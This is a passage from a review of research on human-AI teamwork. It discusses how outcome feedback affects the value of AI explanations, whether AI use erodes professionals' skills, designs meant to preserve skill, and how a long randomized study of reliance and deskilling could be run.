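Only 10 of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis had any condition in which people found out the right answers. Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without this feedback, using the same measure of how much better the team did than its better member (*g*):

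| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Comparisons with AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Feedback made the clearest difference in studies with explanations and seemed to make none in studies without them. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can find out which ones to believe. This fits Chen, Feng and colleagues' theory, because feedback shows people the correct labels. Someone who keeps seeing the AI make mistakes when it highlights the word "Chicago" can learn to distrust it in those cases.

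The evidence is only correlational. None of the 74 studies compared people who got feedback with people who didn't, and the +0.30 rests on 24 comparisons from a few studies. Studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways, although controlling for other features one at a time didn't change the direction of the result. Feedback also doesn't make every explanation useful. In Bansal and colleagues' later experiments with reviews, people got feedback after every case, and explanations still did no better than a confidence score.

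In three studies with detailed data, people learned over time to follow a more accurate AI, but only when the display contained useful signals. Feedback is much harder to provide in practice than in an experiment. Users of a bird-identification app, for example, rarely find out what the bird really was.

Less is known about whether AI improves people's own skill. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) cites a study by Riedl and Bogert in which some chess players improved with AI feedback and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use it. Rani and colleagues also found a hint that the effect on skill depends on the kind of interaction. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation but better on new ones afterwards. Because the study tested many features of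 the conversations, this result could be due to chance and needs to be tested in an experiment.

### Designs that aim to preserve skill

Wu suggests that trainees read each scan before they see the AI's assessment. This is the same as one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing rules, but its purpose here is to make trainees better at reading scans, even if it doesn't improve the current diagnosis. Wu also suggests showing trainees cases where the AI failed, and using AI to look for patterns in a trainee's mistakes across thousands of scans, which no supervisor could do. These are proposals, and Wu calls for research on whether AI speeds up learning or makes trainees less independent.

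People may get used to such designs. As de Jong points out, computer users learn to dismiss repeated warnings without reading them, and they could do the same with a prompt to reflect. Radiologists who have to enter a first answer on every scan might start typing whatever is quickest. Even if they keep thinking, they may come to do so only when the software prompts them, and would then lack the habit when they work without it.

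To prompt only the people who need it, a system would have to judge each professional's competence, and an expert might reasonably resent being told to think again. A first reading also takes time. If it adds 20 seconds to each of 100 scans a day, the radiologist spends an extra 33 minutes on a benefit that may not appear for years, and the hospital could buy a competing product without the delay. De Jong asks whether this is a problem for designers at all, or one for employers and regulators.

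### What a convincing long study would measure

A stronger study would randomly assign professionals to work with or without AI for many months. Both groups would take unaided tests before the AI was introduced, at intervals during its use, and after a break from it. Each test would need new cases of equal difficulty. If only the AI group got worse, lost skill would be a likely explanation. If its members did badly just after using the AI but recovered by the next morning, tiredness or reduced alertness would be more likely.

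The study would also have to measure reliance at several points. Researchers could plant cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong, and track *o* and *u* separately. Otherwise, a team could appear to improve because the AI had improved, even if its members were catching fewer of the AI's errors over time. If researchers recorded every update and gave some updates to half of the users first, they could measure how long people take to relearn a model's weak spots. Giving only some users regular feedback would test Berger and colleagues' idea directly.

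Such a study would need about 820 examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in the Polish centres, from 28.4% to 22.4%. That assumes all doctors are equally good at finding adenomas. Since they aren't, the study would need more examinations, spread over many doctors.

Conversational systems would need separate long-term studies. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows how people adjust to an adviser's reliability over repeated, natural conversations. Talking to an AI gives people more evidence of its competence, but also gives the AI more chances to persuade them.
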